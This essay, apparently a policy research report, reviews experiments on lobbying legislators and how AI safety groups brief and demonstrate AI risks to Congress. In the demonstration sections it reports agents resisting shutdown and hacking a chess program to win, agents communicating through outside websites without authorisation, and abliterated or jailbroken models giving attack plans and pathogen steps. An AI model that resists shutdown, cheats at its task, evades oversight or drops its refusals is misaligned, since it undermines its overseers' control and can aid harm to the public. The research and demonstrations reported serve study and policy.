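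Legislators also take cues from colleagues whose judgement they trust. Cue-taking is hard to measure because people with similar opinions tend to become friends and would often agree anyway. Zelizer could get around this problem because pairs of members in the legislature shared an outer office, where their assistants talked all day. In 2016, Zelizer repeated the briefings and looked for changes among the office-mates of briefed legislators. Over the two years, the effect on an office-mate was about 60% as large as the direct effect. At those rates, a hundred briefings on a bill would gain five cosponsors directly and, if each legislator shared an office, about three more through office-mates. Zelizer expects much less cue-taking on prominent or contested bills, where legislators have better information of their own.

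Similar evidence comes from Congress, though without random assignment. Christian Fong, who also spoke to Grossmann, studied members who joined a committee in the middle of a term, usually because someone had died, resigned or moved. Colleagues who had regularly cosponsored the new member's bills then sided with that member in about four more votes on the committee's subjects over a session. They already voted together 73% of the time, so this noticeably reduced their remaining disagreement. An advocate who convinces one respected member on the relevant committee may therefore gain more than one vote.

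### Emails, calls and opinion polls

The largest measured effects on votes come from constituents. In New Hampshire, Daniel Bergan worked with a coalition campaigning for smoke-free workplaces and randomly chose which of a sample of 120 state legislators its supporters would email. *Seeking Policy Impact?* (Bergan, 2023) reports that the emails raised support on the critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points. Each targeted legislator received only about three emails, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a forum post that applies these trials to AI safety and other causes. A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so even three emails may have been unusual.

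*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) reports a similar experiment with telephone calls, covering all 148 Michigan legislators. The calls concerned a 2011 bill that would have required every school district to adopt a policy against bullying. A consulting firm phoned constituents, told them about a boy who had killed himself after older students assaulted him, and offered to connect them immediately to their legislator's office. Legislators whom the researchers had selected for calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill on final passage.

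*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that aiming for 33 or 65 calls per legislator had no greater effect than aiming for 22. State legislators rarely hear from anyone about a minor bill, so a few calls may tell them all they want to know. There was also little other campaigning on the bill, so the calls had little competition for legislators' attention.

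Polls can inform legislators of constituents' opinions without any calls. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals in 2008 and sent a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with local opinion. An honest poll could also hurt a safety group's case by showing a legislator that voters in the district don't share the group's concerns.

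The same trial shows that estimates from one small legislature can be fragile. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed it and concluded that the poll results had also spread between like-minded legislators, nearly doubling the total effect. Two years later, Coppock withdrew that conclusion because a coding error had treated all the legislators as equally close in ideology. With the error corrected, the model's best estimate of the direct effect on votes was 25 points, but the 95% interval ran from 62.5 points in the same direction to 17.5 points in the opposite direction. The trial was too small to detect the spread of information, so it neither supports nor contradicts Zelizer's finding.

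A friendly reply to a letter is weaker evidence of a legislator's position than a vote. In a trial that Magee summarises, researchers sent all 100 US senators letters from constituents both for and against immigration. Senators were nearly twice as likely to mention their pro-immigration actions when answering the pro-immigration letter. In a separate survey, people who read such selective replies changed their view of where the senator stood. Advocates who count warm replies as support are likely to misjudge legislators' positions in the same way.

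The writer's identity also matters. In another trial that Magee describes, researchers emailed 4,859 state legislators to ask for help registering to vote. 60.5% answered when the sender had a typically white name, compared with 55.3% when the name was typically Black.

A campaign first has to get people to write, and alarming them may be the wrong way to do it. Magee reports on two experiments in which Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed 101,451 people about climate change. Adding a paragraph on the threat to readers' health or food moved their opinions towards the campaign's position but cut the number of petition signatures by 13% and 15%. Levine and Kline suggest that the messages made people feel short of resources and so less willing to give time. It is unclear whether the same is true of AI, but a safety group could easily test this on its own mailing list.

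### Professional lobbyists

Lobbyists have had more mixed results. For *Social Lobbying* (2022), Grose, Lopez and colleagues had a lobbying firm invite a random third of California's legislators to meet in a restaurant and another third to meet in their Capitol offices. The firm left the rest alone. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked for the same public post in support of a policy. In *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, published by Good Authority, the researchers report that support was more than 25 points higher in the restaurant group than in either of the other two. Camp and colleagues give the effect as 12 points, so its size is uncertain. Each group had only about 40 of the 120 legislators.

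The office meetings had no clear effect, and the restaurant meetings worked least well with legislators whose ideology was far from the client's. Grose and colleagues think the restaurant meetings worked better because people are more relaxed and less often interrupted outside the office. Another possible reason is that agreeing to dinner is already a small commitment.

Camp and colleagues ran four trials with three lobbyists who had good connections in the legislatures concerned. None of the trials found an effect:

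| Trial | Lobbyist and method | Outcome | Without the lobbyist's information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016, southern state, 81 members | Citizen advocate, in person | Cosponsored a veterans' bill | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| May 2016, northern state, 210 members | College's own lobbyist, email | Tweeted support for student aid or college building grants | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| January 2017, northern state, 206 members | The same lobbyist, email and post | The same | 3.4% | 2.4% |
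| March 2018, northern state, 196 members | Head of a trade association, email | Tweeted support for student aid | 0% | 0% |

In the second and third trials, the lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet, and only the treated ones also received a page of research. These trials therefore measure what the research added to a request, and provide little evidence about lobbying as a whole. In the fourth trial, no legislator in either group tweeted, but with 96 legislators in the treated group, the true rate of tweeting under treatment could still be as high as about 3%.

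The first trial is the most informative, because the advocate was a disabled veteran who met 22 of 24 assigned legislators face to face. After adjustment for differences between the bills, the advocate's estimated effect was −1.2 points (standard error 2.1). The 95% interval runs from about −5 to +3, which just excludes the 5-point gain Zelizer had found in the same legislature a year earlier.

A veterans' caucus staffer gave the same information to a different set of legislators, who cosponsored 26.7% of the time. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than a lobbyist, which would fit Crawford and Sobel's model. But the staffer was assigned two popular bills unusually often. Adjusting for this reduces the staffer's effect to 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, which is compatible with no effect. These briefings also took place in the same year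 and legislature as Zelizer's second study, so they are probably the same meetings and should not count as separate confirmation.

### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Clicking on a link or sending an aide to a meeting takes an office little effort, while a vote or a cosponsorship goes on the legislator's record. Kalla and Broockman found a large effect on who attended meetings but none on cosponsorship. The experiment with emails about AI also measured attention, so a third more clicks would not necessarily lead to a third more votes.

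The messages also differed. Legislators learn how some voters feel from constituents' calls and what a programme does from a lobbyist's research page, and they may care more about how voters feel. Camp and colleagues cite a 2020 trial by Alan Yan in which a call from an interest group's employee did not increase support for the group's bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

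Camp and colleagues tested lobbying on bills that other people had already written and that, in three of the four trials, were heading for the floor. They suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when someone is choosing a bill's subject or drafting its text. No trial in this section tested lobbying at those earlier stages.

Outsiders have more influence over low-profile bills. Bergan notes that the bullying bill had little press coverage and no clear party line, and expects smaller effects on well-known, polarising issues. Safety advocates could once have counted AI as a low-profile subject, but that is harder after an election year in which members of both parties fought over preemption and chip exports.

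Congressional offices are also much busier than state legislative ones. Relative to population, three emails to a legislator with 3,000 constituents are equivalent to about 760 in a US House district. *Writing Your Representatives* cites a figure of 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week for members of Congress in 2013. Its rough model, which scales the state results by population and then doubles the requirement, estimates that changing one outcome takes 17,000 messages in the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million in Congress (range 810,000 to 17 million). The model assumes that each message adds a little to the effect, which is hard to reconcile with the Michigan trial, where 65 calls did no more than 22. If only the first few messages count, advocates would do better to spread them over many offices, provided those offices notice them at all.

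The evidence on whether opposed legislators can be moved is mixed. Zelizer's briefings and the California dinners both worked best with people who were already inclined to agree, but in Michigan, Bergan and Cole found no reliable difference by party or by the closeness of the last election. Constituents may be able to reach opponents whom a lobbyist cannot. However, in a survey experiment that Bergan describes, local officials who read an imaginary email about the minimum wage thought the writer understood the subject less well if the writer disagreed with them. They rated that writer's understanding more highly if the email cited a study.

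Chance probably explains part of the conflict too. Suppose a trial splits 100 legislators into two equal groups, and half of them would support the bill without any contact. The standard error of the difference is then 10 points, so a gap would have to be about 20 points to be statistically significant. Adjusting for party and past votes makes the estimate more precise, but a small trial that finds a significant effect will still tend to overstate it. The 20-point effect in New Hampshire is therefore much more useful as evidence that emails can work than as a forecast for the next campaign.

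### From ordinary bills to an unprecedented risk

Some of these findings should carry over to AI because they concern how legislative offices work more than the subject. A scheduler handles a meeting request about AI in much the same way as one about chemicals. Constituents help a group get meetings, and legislators who are already sympathetic are the most likely to act on a briefing. A group that can hold only a few meetings has good reason to start with sympathetic legislators.

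The trials provide much less evidence about how to persuade someone that the danger is real. Michigan legislators already knew what bullying was, and supporting veterans' bills didn't require them to accept a disputed forecast. A legislator who doubts that AI could escape human control has a different kind of doubt from one who hasn't read a scholarship bill, and 15 minutes may not be enough to resolve it. Calls from worried voters can show that the issue matters politically, but they are not evidence about the technology. Other experiments address how officials change their beliefs when they see evidence.

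The trials also leave open how well lobbying works against well-funded opposition. One conservative Christian group and some Republican legislators opposed the Michigan bill, but it faced nothing like the lobbying budgets of AI companies. If a company answers each briefing with one of its own, the effect of the original briefings could shrink to nothing. It could also grow, if legislators had previously heard only from the company. None of these trials randomised both sides' contacts, so they can't show which is more likely.

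These experiments also leave out many of the most influential legislators. Camp and colleagues excluded party leaders from their three northern trials because the lobbyists could not risk leaving them uncontacted. Even a reliable 12-point gain among ordinary members matters little if a committee chair or majority leader never brings the bill to a vote. Since the researchers measured outcomes within weeks or a single session, they would also have missed the gradual build-up of familiarity that Kingdon thought necessary before a policy window opens.

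Safety groups could collect better evidence themselves. Since no small organisation can brief every state legislator at once, it could choose at random whom to brief first, then compare cosponsorship between briefed and unbriefed legislators before briefing the rest. ControlAI, for example, reports a sign-up rate for the lawmakers it has briefed, but without such a comparison, nobody can tell how many would have signed anyway. Cue-taking complicates the design because briefed legislators can influence unbriefed colleagues, which would make the briefing's effect look smaller than it was. Randomising by state would largely avoid this, but would leave at most 50 states to compare.

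## Demonstrations of AI, and why some officials call them incremental

Safety groups also try to show legislators what AI can do, by letting them use it or watch someone else use it. In Rasmusen's terms, a live demonstration makes a claim easier to check, because a staffer can type in a question and read the answer instead of relying on a lobbyist's account. The organisers still choose the system and usually the task, and the legislator still has to judge what today's result implies about systems that don't exist yet.

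### Exhibitions, boot camps and briefings

On 24 February 2025, research groups from 14 universities set up demonstrations in the Rayburn House Office Building at an event organised by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. According to its statement, *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition*, visitors tried tools that designed new viruses, faked voices and misrepresented drone deployments. MIT AI Alignment, a student group, showed a system that collects public information about local businesses and phones them in a synthetic voice that can hold a conversation. Many congressional staff came, but the statement names only one member, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and trained physicist. The Center was "confident" that the event would help motivate Congress to legislate, but reported no measure of its effect.

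Stanford's boot camps are longer and cover much more than risk. The programme for Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 24 staff members from both parties and both chambers, who spent three days in California that August. The fifteen sessions covered subjects such as chips, health care, robotics, energy and national security, including one on making AI safe and robust and a final one on AI agents. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke at dinner. Some attendees help write AI law, including an aide to Representative Jay Obernolte who was working on a national framework with preemption. The programme describes no test of whether the sessions changed anyone's opinions.

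NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska funded by the Department of Homeland Security, has demonstrated "abliterated" chatbots, which have had their mechanism for refusing dangerous requests disabled. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), a Politico story reprinted by the House Homeland Security Committee, describes a closed session for House members in April 2026. The researchers had asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. The ordinary model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

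NCITE returned on 1 September with seven laptop stations, open to members, staff and other federal employees. Representative Don Bacon, who stopped at all seven, had not known about abliterated models, which are altered to remove their refusals. One staffer asked a chatbot whether to carry out the attack the chatbot had just planned, and it answered yes. The invitation to come back is a better sign of interest than any of the quotations, though NCITE reports no measurement of whether opinions or votes changed.

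CivAI, a nonprofit that specialises in live software demonstrations, has given more than 100 briefings to government and civil society groups since 2023. Pluribus News reports that it showed legislative staff in Sacramento simulated scam emails, compromising deepfakes and scandalous news articles. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* describes a later tour of about two dozen private demonstrations for lawmakers' offices, committees and security officials. CivAI had built an app that got two older models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to produce what looked like instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax. CivAI says senior staff in one congressional office were shocked because an AI company's lobbyists had told them two weeks earlier that safeguards prevented this. The demonstration let CivAI contradict the lobbyists' claim in front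 of the people who had heard it, which is hard to do with a briefing paper.

Most of these demonstrations concern misuse, meaning harm that a person does with AI. A legislator who leaves worried about bomb recipes has a reason to support safeguards on chatbots, or limits on models that anyone can download and alter, but may be no closer to believing that an AI system could escape its operators' control. Palisade Research, another nonprofit, works on the problem of losing control. It found that some frontier agents resist being shut down even when told not to, and that some cheat at chess by hacking the program that runs the game. It has briefed executive officials and members of both chambers, and says that members of Congress have cited its research repeatedly. Their offices evidently found the work useful, but perhaps for a case they already wanted to make.

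Attendance is also a poor measure of influence because visitors choose to come. Foster, for example, probably needed less persuading than most members who stayed away.

### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 seems to have shaped opinion in Washington more than any of these demonstrations had. The launch came nearly two and a half years after GPT-4's, and it went badly. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* describes technical bugs, confusion about which version was answering and the sudden withdrawal of older models. Several prominent publications asked whether progress was slowing. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, wrote that people in Washington who barely used AI were asking what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed.

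Two days after the release, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI) harmful and "now effectively proven wrong". AGI usually means AI that can do any cognitive task about as well as a person.

Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints Sacks's argument that AI is not following the "rapid take-off" pessimists predicted, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and becomes a superintelligence. Sacks observes that the leading models score about the same on benchmarks, companies keep overtaking one another, and models are developing different strengths, none of which should happen during a takeoff in his view. Because five large American companies are competing and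 open models offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, he expects a balance of power with no single dominant AI. He also expects specialised applications to capture much of the value. He argues that people remain necessary because models don't set their own goals, need heavy prompting and produce work that someone must check. He concludes that predictions of mass job loss are as overhyped as AGI, but concedes that the situation could change.

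Tyler Cowen, the economist who co-writes Marginal Revolution, was pleased with GPT-5 and agreed that it counted against the more extreme scenarios, whether destructive or utopian. Others replied that Sacks and the press had misread the pace of progress. Obsolete argued that both were comparing GPT-5 with rivals a few months old, while remembering GPT-4 beside much older technology. Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's AI plan, thought AI's usefulness had grown more in the year to April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Zvi's blog post *GPT-5*, which includes Ball's remark, warned of "a very false impression" taking hold in Washington.

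The launch probably didn't change policy. Obsolete notes that President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China came soon after Sacks's post. But Zvi, who also thought the chip decision a mistake, points out that the administration had been pursuing market share for American chips for months. Nvidia had announced in July that it expected licences for the H20. GPT-5 seems to have given a convenient argument to people who had already made up their minds, though it may have reassured others who hadn't.

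### Sacks's premises in December 2026

The observation that models cluster in capability has held up best. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one composite index of benchmarks and was three points behind on another, according to Zvi in *AI #195*. But the gap between companies doesn't measure how fast they are all advancing. In the same month, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Leapfrogging also doesn't rule out a later takeoff; at most, it shows that one had not begun by August 2025.

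Sacks was also right that open models would matter, but they have spread danger along with power. NCITE counts more than 5,000 abliterated models, up from none in 2023. Anyone can download one and run it on a computer where no company or police force can see what they ask it. The evidence on specialisation is mixed. Businesses may well buy narrow applications, but the best model on the Remote Labor Index is a general-purpose one.

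The premise about human direction has weakened most. Agents now finish some of that index's projects without someone prompting them at each stage. They fail on more than half, so people still have to check the results. In September 2026, researchers also found OpenAI agents using outside websites to communicate without authorisation, according to a Reuters report listed on CivAI's *Press* page.

The takeoff has not happened, but some people who build AI now think it is close, including Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports his warning that upcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves, and that people might lose control of them.

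Competition might keep AI in check even if progress is fast. The commentator Prakash Narayanan, interviewed in Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, expects AI to be improving itself within a year but puts the chance of doom by 2050 at zero. He argues, much as Sacks does, that no single AI can dominate the future because there are many players and someone has to pay for every data centre. Benchmarks cannot settle his disagreement with safety advocates, who answer that competition also gives each company a reason to cut corners, and that a balance of power among AI systems would not necessarily leave people in charge.

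Persuading an official that AI is advancing quickly may not win their support for regulation. By May 2026, Sacks had left his White House post and was arguing that stopping AI progress "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" (Bove, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*). Someone who holds that view might take a demonstration of rapid progress as a reason to go faster.

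### Why fast progress can look small

Much of the disagreement over GPT-5 comes from what it is compared with. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures programming tasks by how long they take a human programmer, and estimates the longest task that a model can complete half the time. Obsolete gives METR's estimates as nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and seventeen minutes for GPT-5. The length grew about 33-fold in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and about 27-fold in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That is a doubling every 6.7 months before GPT-4 and every 6.1 months after it, so progress on this measure had sped up slightly.

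At the later pace, a new model can handle tasks about 12% longer than a rival released a month earlier could, four times as long as one released a year earlier could, and 27 times as long as GPT-4 could. Someone who tries every new model will see small improvements. GPT-4 had few rivals when it came out, so the public saw nearly three years of progress at once.

Benchmarks can also hide progress, because a score cannot exceed 100%. On one general knowledge test, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, which left GPT-5 little room to improve. But on a harder test of real software problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%. Many everyday users would notice neither change, because a much better model gives the same answer to a simple question.

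Public products are also an unreliable guide to what companies can build. Zvi quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying the company could have made another giant model but was short of chips, so it designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run. Shortly before the launch, an unreleased OpenAI model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues that progress looks faster when judged by the slower, more expensive versions, and faster still inside the companies. In autumn 2026 Google restricted access to a new Gemini model over safety concerns, according to a Guardian report that Shapira lists in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Officials may be further behind than the public. Kasten describes people whose employers bar them from using a particular model, so they judge AI by whatever they have at home.

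Many tasks also have thresholds below which improvement makes little practical difference. Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all go right, each with the same chance of success. If that chance is 90%, the chance of completing the task is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 99% per step, it is about 82%.

| Success per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps | Number of steps completed half the time |
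|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | below 0.01% | 3 |
| 90% | 12% | below 0.01% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

A legislator who watches a model attempt one step ten times will typically see nine successes before an improvement and ten after it. That difference turns a system that usually fails at the whole task into one that usually succeeds, even though it looks minor. Officials who see only finished work may instead conclude that nothing has changed, because a system whose success rate per step rises from 80% to 90% makes half as many errors but still fails at the whole task seven times out of eight.

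Real tasks are less tidy than the table suggests. If an agent that succeeds at 90% of steps can also notice and fix half of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 95%, which triples its success rate on the whole task. But if one misunderstanding at the start spoils everything after it, more care at each later step will not help. The table shows only that small gains can have large effects.

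Thresholds are a particular problem for rules that compare each new model with the last. When OpenAI released open models in August 2025, it concluded that they might "marginally increase biological capabilities" compared with other open models. Obsolete objects that a series of marginal increases could end with a model able to guide someone through every step of starting a pandemic, and no one can recall a model that people have downloaded. A rule that names a dangerous level of capability in advance would avoid this problem, although regulators would have to agree on the level and how to measure it.

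### How officials change their minds

Experiments with officials give some reason to think that evidence can change their views. For *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Nathan Lee (2022) surveyed US state and local policymakers and showed them established expert findings on three policy debates. Their beliefs and policy preferences moved towards the evidence whether it suited Republicans or Democrats. Those who started furthest from the evidence moved most, partly because those who already agreed with the experts had little room to move.

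A less encouraging Danish study, *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard et al., 2019), tested 954 local politicians and found that they interpreted evidence in line with their existing attitudes. The researchers expected more evidence to reduce this bias, but it made the bias stronger. This result is compatible with Lee's if officials accept a clear expert conclusion more readily than figures they have to interpret themselves. AI resembles the Danish case more than Lee's because experts disagree about the danger, and people have cited the release of GPT-5 as evidence both of a stall and of a steady rise.

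For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville asked people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops to estimate the effect of a development programme, showed them study results and asked again. Policymakers paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were, so an imprecise study could move them almost as much as a precise one. They also responded more to good news than to bad. If officials treat AI in the same way, a single vivid demonstration may influence them more than it should, and so may a single disappointing product, which could undo an advocate's earlier gains.

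Officials do give some weight to the quality of evidence. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues found that Brazilian municipal officials were willing to pay to see research results and valued larger studies more, perhaps because a large sample is easier to appreciate than a narrow margin of error. In a second experiment, telling mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use them. But the letters were cheap and mayors could adopt them on their own authority, whereas a member of Congress who becomes convinced about AI still needs hundreds of colleagues to vote for a bill.

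These experiments used written or spoken summaries of research on ordinary policies. A demonstration is more vivid and usually shows that something can happen, without estimating how often. So the findings are at best suggestive about demonstrations. An organiser could stagger the sessions at random, as with briefings, to create a comparison group, and ask both groups the same few questions before the event, straight afterwards and three months later.

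### Where the sceptics have a point

Some officials had heard too many bad forecasts. Goldman (2025) recalls in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* that Altman said in late 2024 that AGI might arrive in 2025, while Elon Musk suggested 2025 or 2026. In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and it did not. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, wrote in The New York Times after GPT-5 that AGI by 2027 now seemed remote. Under most definitions of AGI, that narrow forecast would be correct.

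Many of the failed predictions came from executives whose companies gained investment and attention from the predictions. Safety advocates repeated some of them, and a busy legislator may not remember who made which. Forecasters who gave a sudden takeoff only a modest chance were not wrong when it didn't happen, but they could say the same after almost any outcome. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Goldman that executives had stopped talking about AGI to avoid regulation. He may be right, but that wouldn't make the earlier forecasts any more accurate.

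Benchmarks can also exaggerate AI's abilities. Obsolete defends the pace of progress but cites 2025 METR research which found that AI tools could slow programmers down even when the programmers thought the tools were helping. METR also found that AI-written code that passed automated tests often needed much more work before it was usable.

TIME's reporter could not tell whether the recipes in CivAI's app would work. Anthropic had already tested how much its models could help a novice make dangerous pathogens, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below the company's threshold for danger. Google said it could not verify research it had not been able to review. CivAI replied that independent biologists and virologists had found the steps "by and large correct". Both sides could be right, since accurate instructions may not be enough for someone without laboratory skills. With abliterated models, legislators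 should also ask how much a chatbot adds to what a determined person could already find elsewhere.

Palisade's shutdown experiments show how much a model's behaviour can depend on the wording of its instructions. In mid-2025 two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, re-examined the test and argued that the models faced conflicting instructions to finish the task and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models complied. Palisade then ran more versions and found that some models still interfered with the shutdown mechanism even when explicitly told not to, though the rate varied greatly with the phrasing. The behaviour is real, but a legislator who sees one striking run learns little about how often it would occur in ordinary use.

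A harmless failure in a test doesn't prove that a harmful one will follow. An agent that cheats at chess has broken a rule that nobody had much reason to enforce, and its developer might easily correct the behavior before giving it more important work. But the cheating does show that such systems don't always do what their users intend. It would take separate evidence to tell whether the same tendency would persist in more capable systems under better training and closer supervision.

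### Making a demonstration harder to dismiss

The simplest way to keep visitors from suspecting a trick is to let them choose the task. Garbarino's kidnapping question is a good example because the answer was about members of Congress and the researchers had not scripted it. Pedro Allende, an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, called NCITE's hands-on format "irreplaceable" for members of Congress, compared with a briefing or a piece of paper. The only evidence for this method so far is how people reacted on the day.

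A demonstration can also compare models. NCITE gave the same request to an ordinary model and an abliterated one, so visitors could see what the safeguards did. To show progress, an organiser could give one task to the best models of this year, last year and the year before. That would directly address the objection that progress is incremental, provided the task isn't one that the newest model happens to do unusually well. According to Zvi, one commentator who tried this with GPT-5 and an early GPT-4 had difficulty finding an interesting task that the old model could do at all.

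Good records help a group answer critics, though they don't always help with officials. In *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade*, Volkov describes storing all the data from an experiment and having someone independently trace each published claim back to it. An organiser who keeps such records can also report how many attempts failed. Vivalt and Coville's results suggest that many officials would respond too little to that information, but an opposing lobbyist would ask for it, and an office that has repeated an exaggerated claim may not invite the group again. Outside experts can help for the same reason, as CivAI's reviewers did.

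Registering a prediction in advance addresses the suspicion that a group ran many tests and showed only the one that worked. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a type of system is dangerous. With enough attempts, an advocate could find an alarming result 90% of the time if the system is dangerous and 60% of the time if it isn't, so that result should raise the legislator's estimate only to about 27%. If the advocate must name the test beforehand, suppose the alarming result would occur 60% of the time if the system is dangerous and 10% of the time if it isn't. The same result should then raise the estimate to 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show how naming the test first can make a result stronger evidence by making a false alarm less likely.

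Some old forecasts have done well. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, published a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. Collier (2026) calls its predictions "frighteningly accurate" in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo presented the story as plausible and was not confident of every detail, which makes it harder to score. People are also more likely to revisit a forecast that came true than one that failed.

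Extending the trend from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in METR's measurements would have given a forecast of about one hour and forty minutes for August 2025, somewhat below GPT-5's actual result. If an advocate had submitted that forecast to a committee in 2023, it would have been harder to call GPT-5 a disappointment. But METR only published the measure in 2025, so nobody could have made that exact forecast at the time.

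There is little evidence that registration itself increases trust. Sarahanne Field and colleagues tested this on 209 academics in *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings* (2020). The result was ambiguous, partly because many participants had not noticed whether the study they read was preregistered. A legislative assistant would probably be even less likely to notice. An advocate would do better to give the office a one-page prediction in January, stating the test and what result would count as a failure, and return in June whatever the outcome. By Potters and van Winden's reasoning, the prediction is worth listening to because the advocate would lose credibility with that office if it failed.

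## Surveys of voters, legislators and their staff

Legislators who accept the evidence about AI still have to consider how voters would react to a law, so advocates often bring polls to meetings. By late 2026 the polls looked very favourable to the advocates. In October the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026) describes a September survey of more than 7,000 adults, 70% of whom were more worried than excited about AI. In NBC's exit poll for the 3 November election, about two-thirds of voters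 expected AI to do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reports.

Most voters wanted AI development to slow down even before the alarming events of 2026. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported in 2023 that 72% of voters wanted slower development and 8% wanted it faster, based on a poll commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. The institute later asked about specific rules in a survey covered by Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. Verasight also asked about specific rules in *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026).

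| Poll | Respondents | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 2023 | 1,001 | Pace of development | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | 1,228 | Safety rules and government approval before release, or no rules for developers | 73% rules, 7% no rules, 20% unsure |
| Verasight, April 2026 | 2,840 | Amount of regulation | 91% at least some, 57% significant |

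The wording explains some of the difference between the last two rows. The AI Policy Institute offered strict rules or none, so anyone who wanted mild rules had to pick the strict option or say they were unsure. Verasight let people choose a degree, and about a third of voters wanted some regulation but not a significant amount. When Verasight asked who should be responsible for AI safety, 43% chose companies, 28% government and 26% independent third parties. Some who chose companies may have meant that companies should bear the burden under someone else's supervision, but an advocate of a new federal regulator can't count all of the 91% as supporters.

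Advocates also cite a finding that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows. The podcast host Wiblin cited it after the election and added that almost 80% of Republicans agreed. Those numbers match a spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, which asked about rules for AI safety and data security together. If they come from that survey, they are a year and a half old, and some respondents may have been thinking mainly of their personal data. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, so Wiblin's claim that the two parties feel roughly the same about AI is true of some questions but not all.

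British opinion looks similar. In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Of these, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% supported outlawing AI smarter than humans. At least a quarter therefore supported requiring proof of safety but did not support a ban.

In the newest American result, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a poll for their newsletter, Transformer, found voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. That president will take office in January 2029, after the Congress that advocates are now lobbying has ended.

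### How much AI matters to voters

Most voters supported slowing AI down in 2023, but over the next three years Congress passed no law requiring frontier developers to show that their systems are safe. Legislators know that people can agree with a proposal without caring much about it.

The best-known evidence that voters now care about AI comes from the NBC exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56%. Sources differ on what the question covered. Hickok and Rotenberg's *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) gives the subject as "AI and data centers", as do Lau and colleagues, who write of an apparent mandate to deal with AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*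 (2026) gives it as "AI data centers". Under either wording, the 56% could include both voters angry about a building site and voters afraid of superintelligence.

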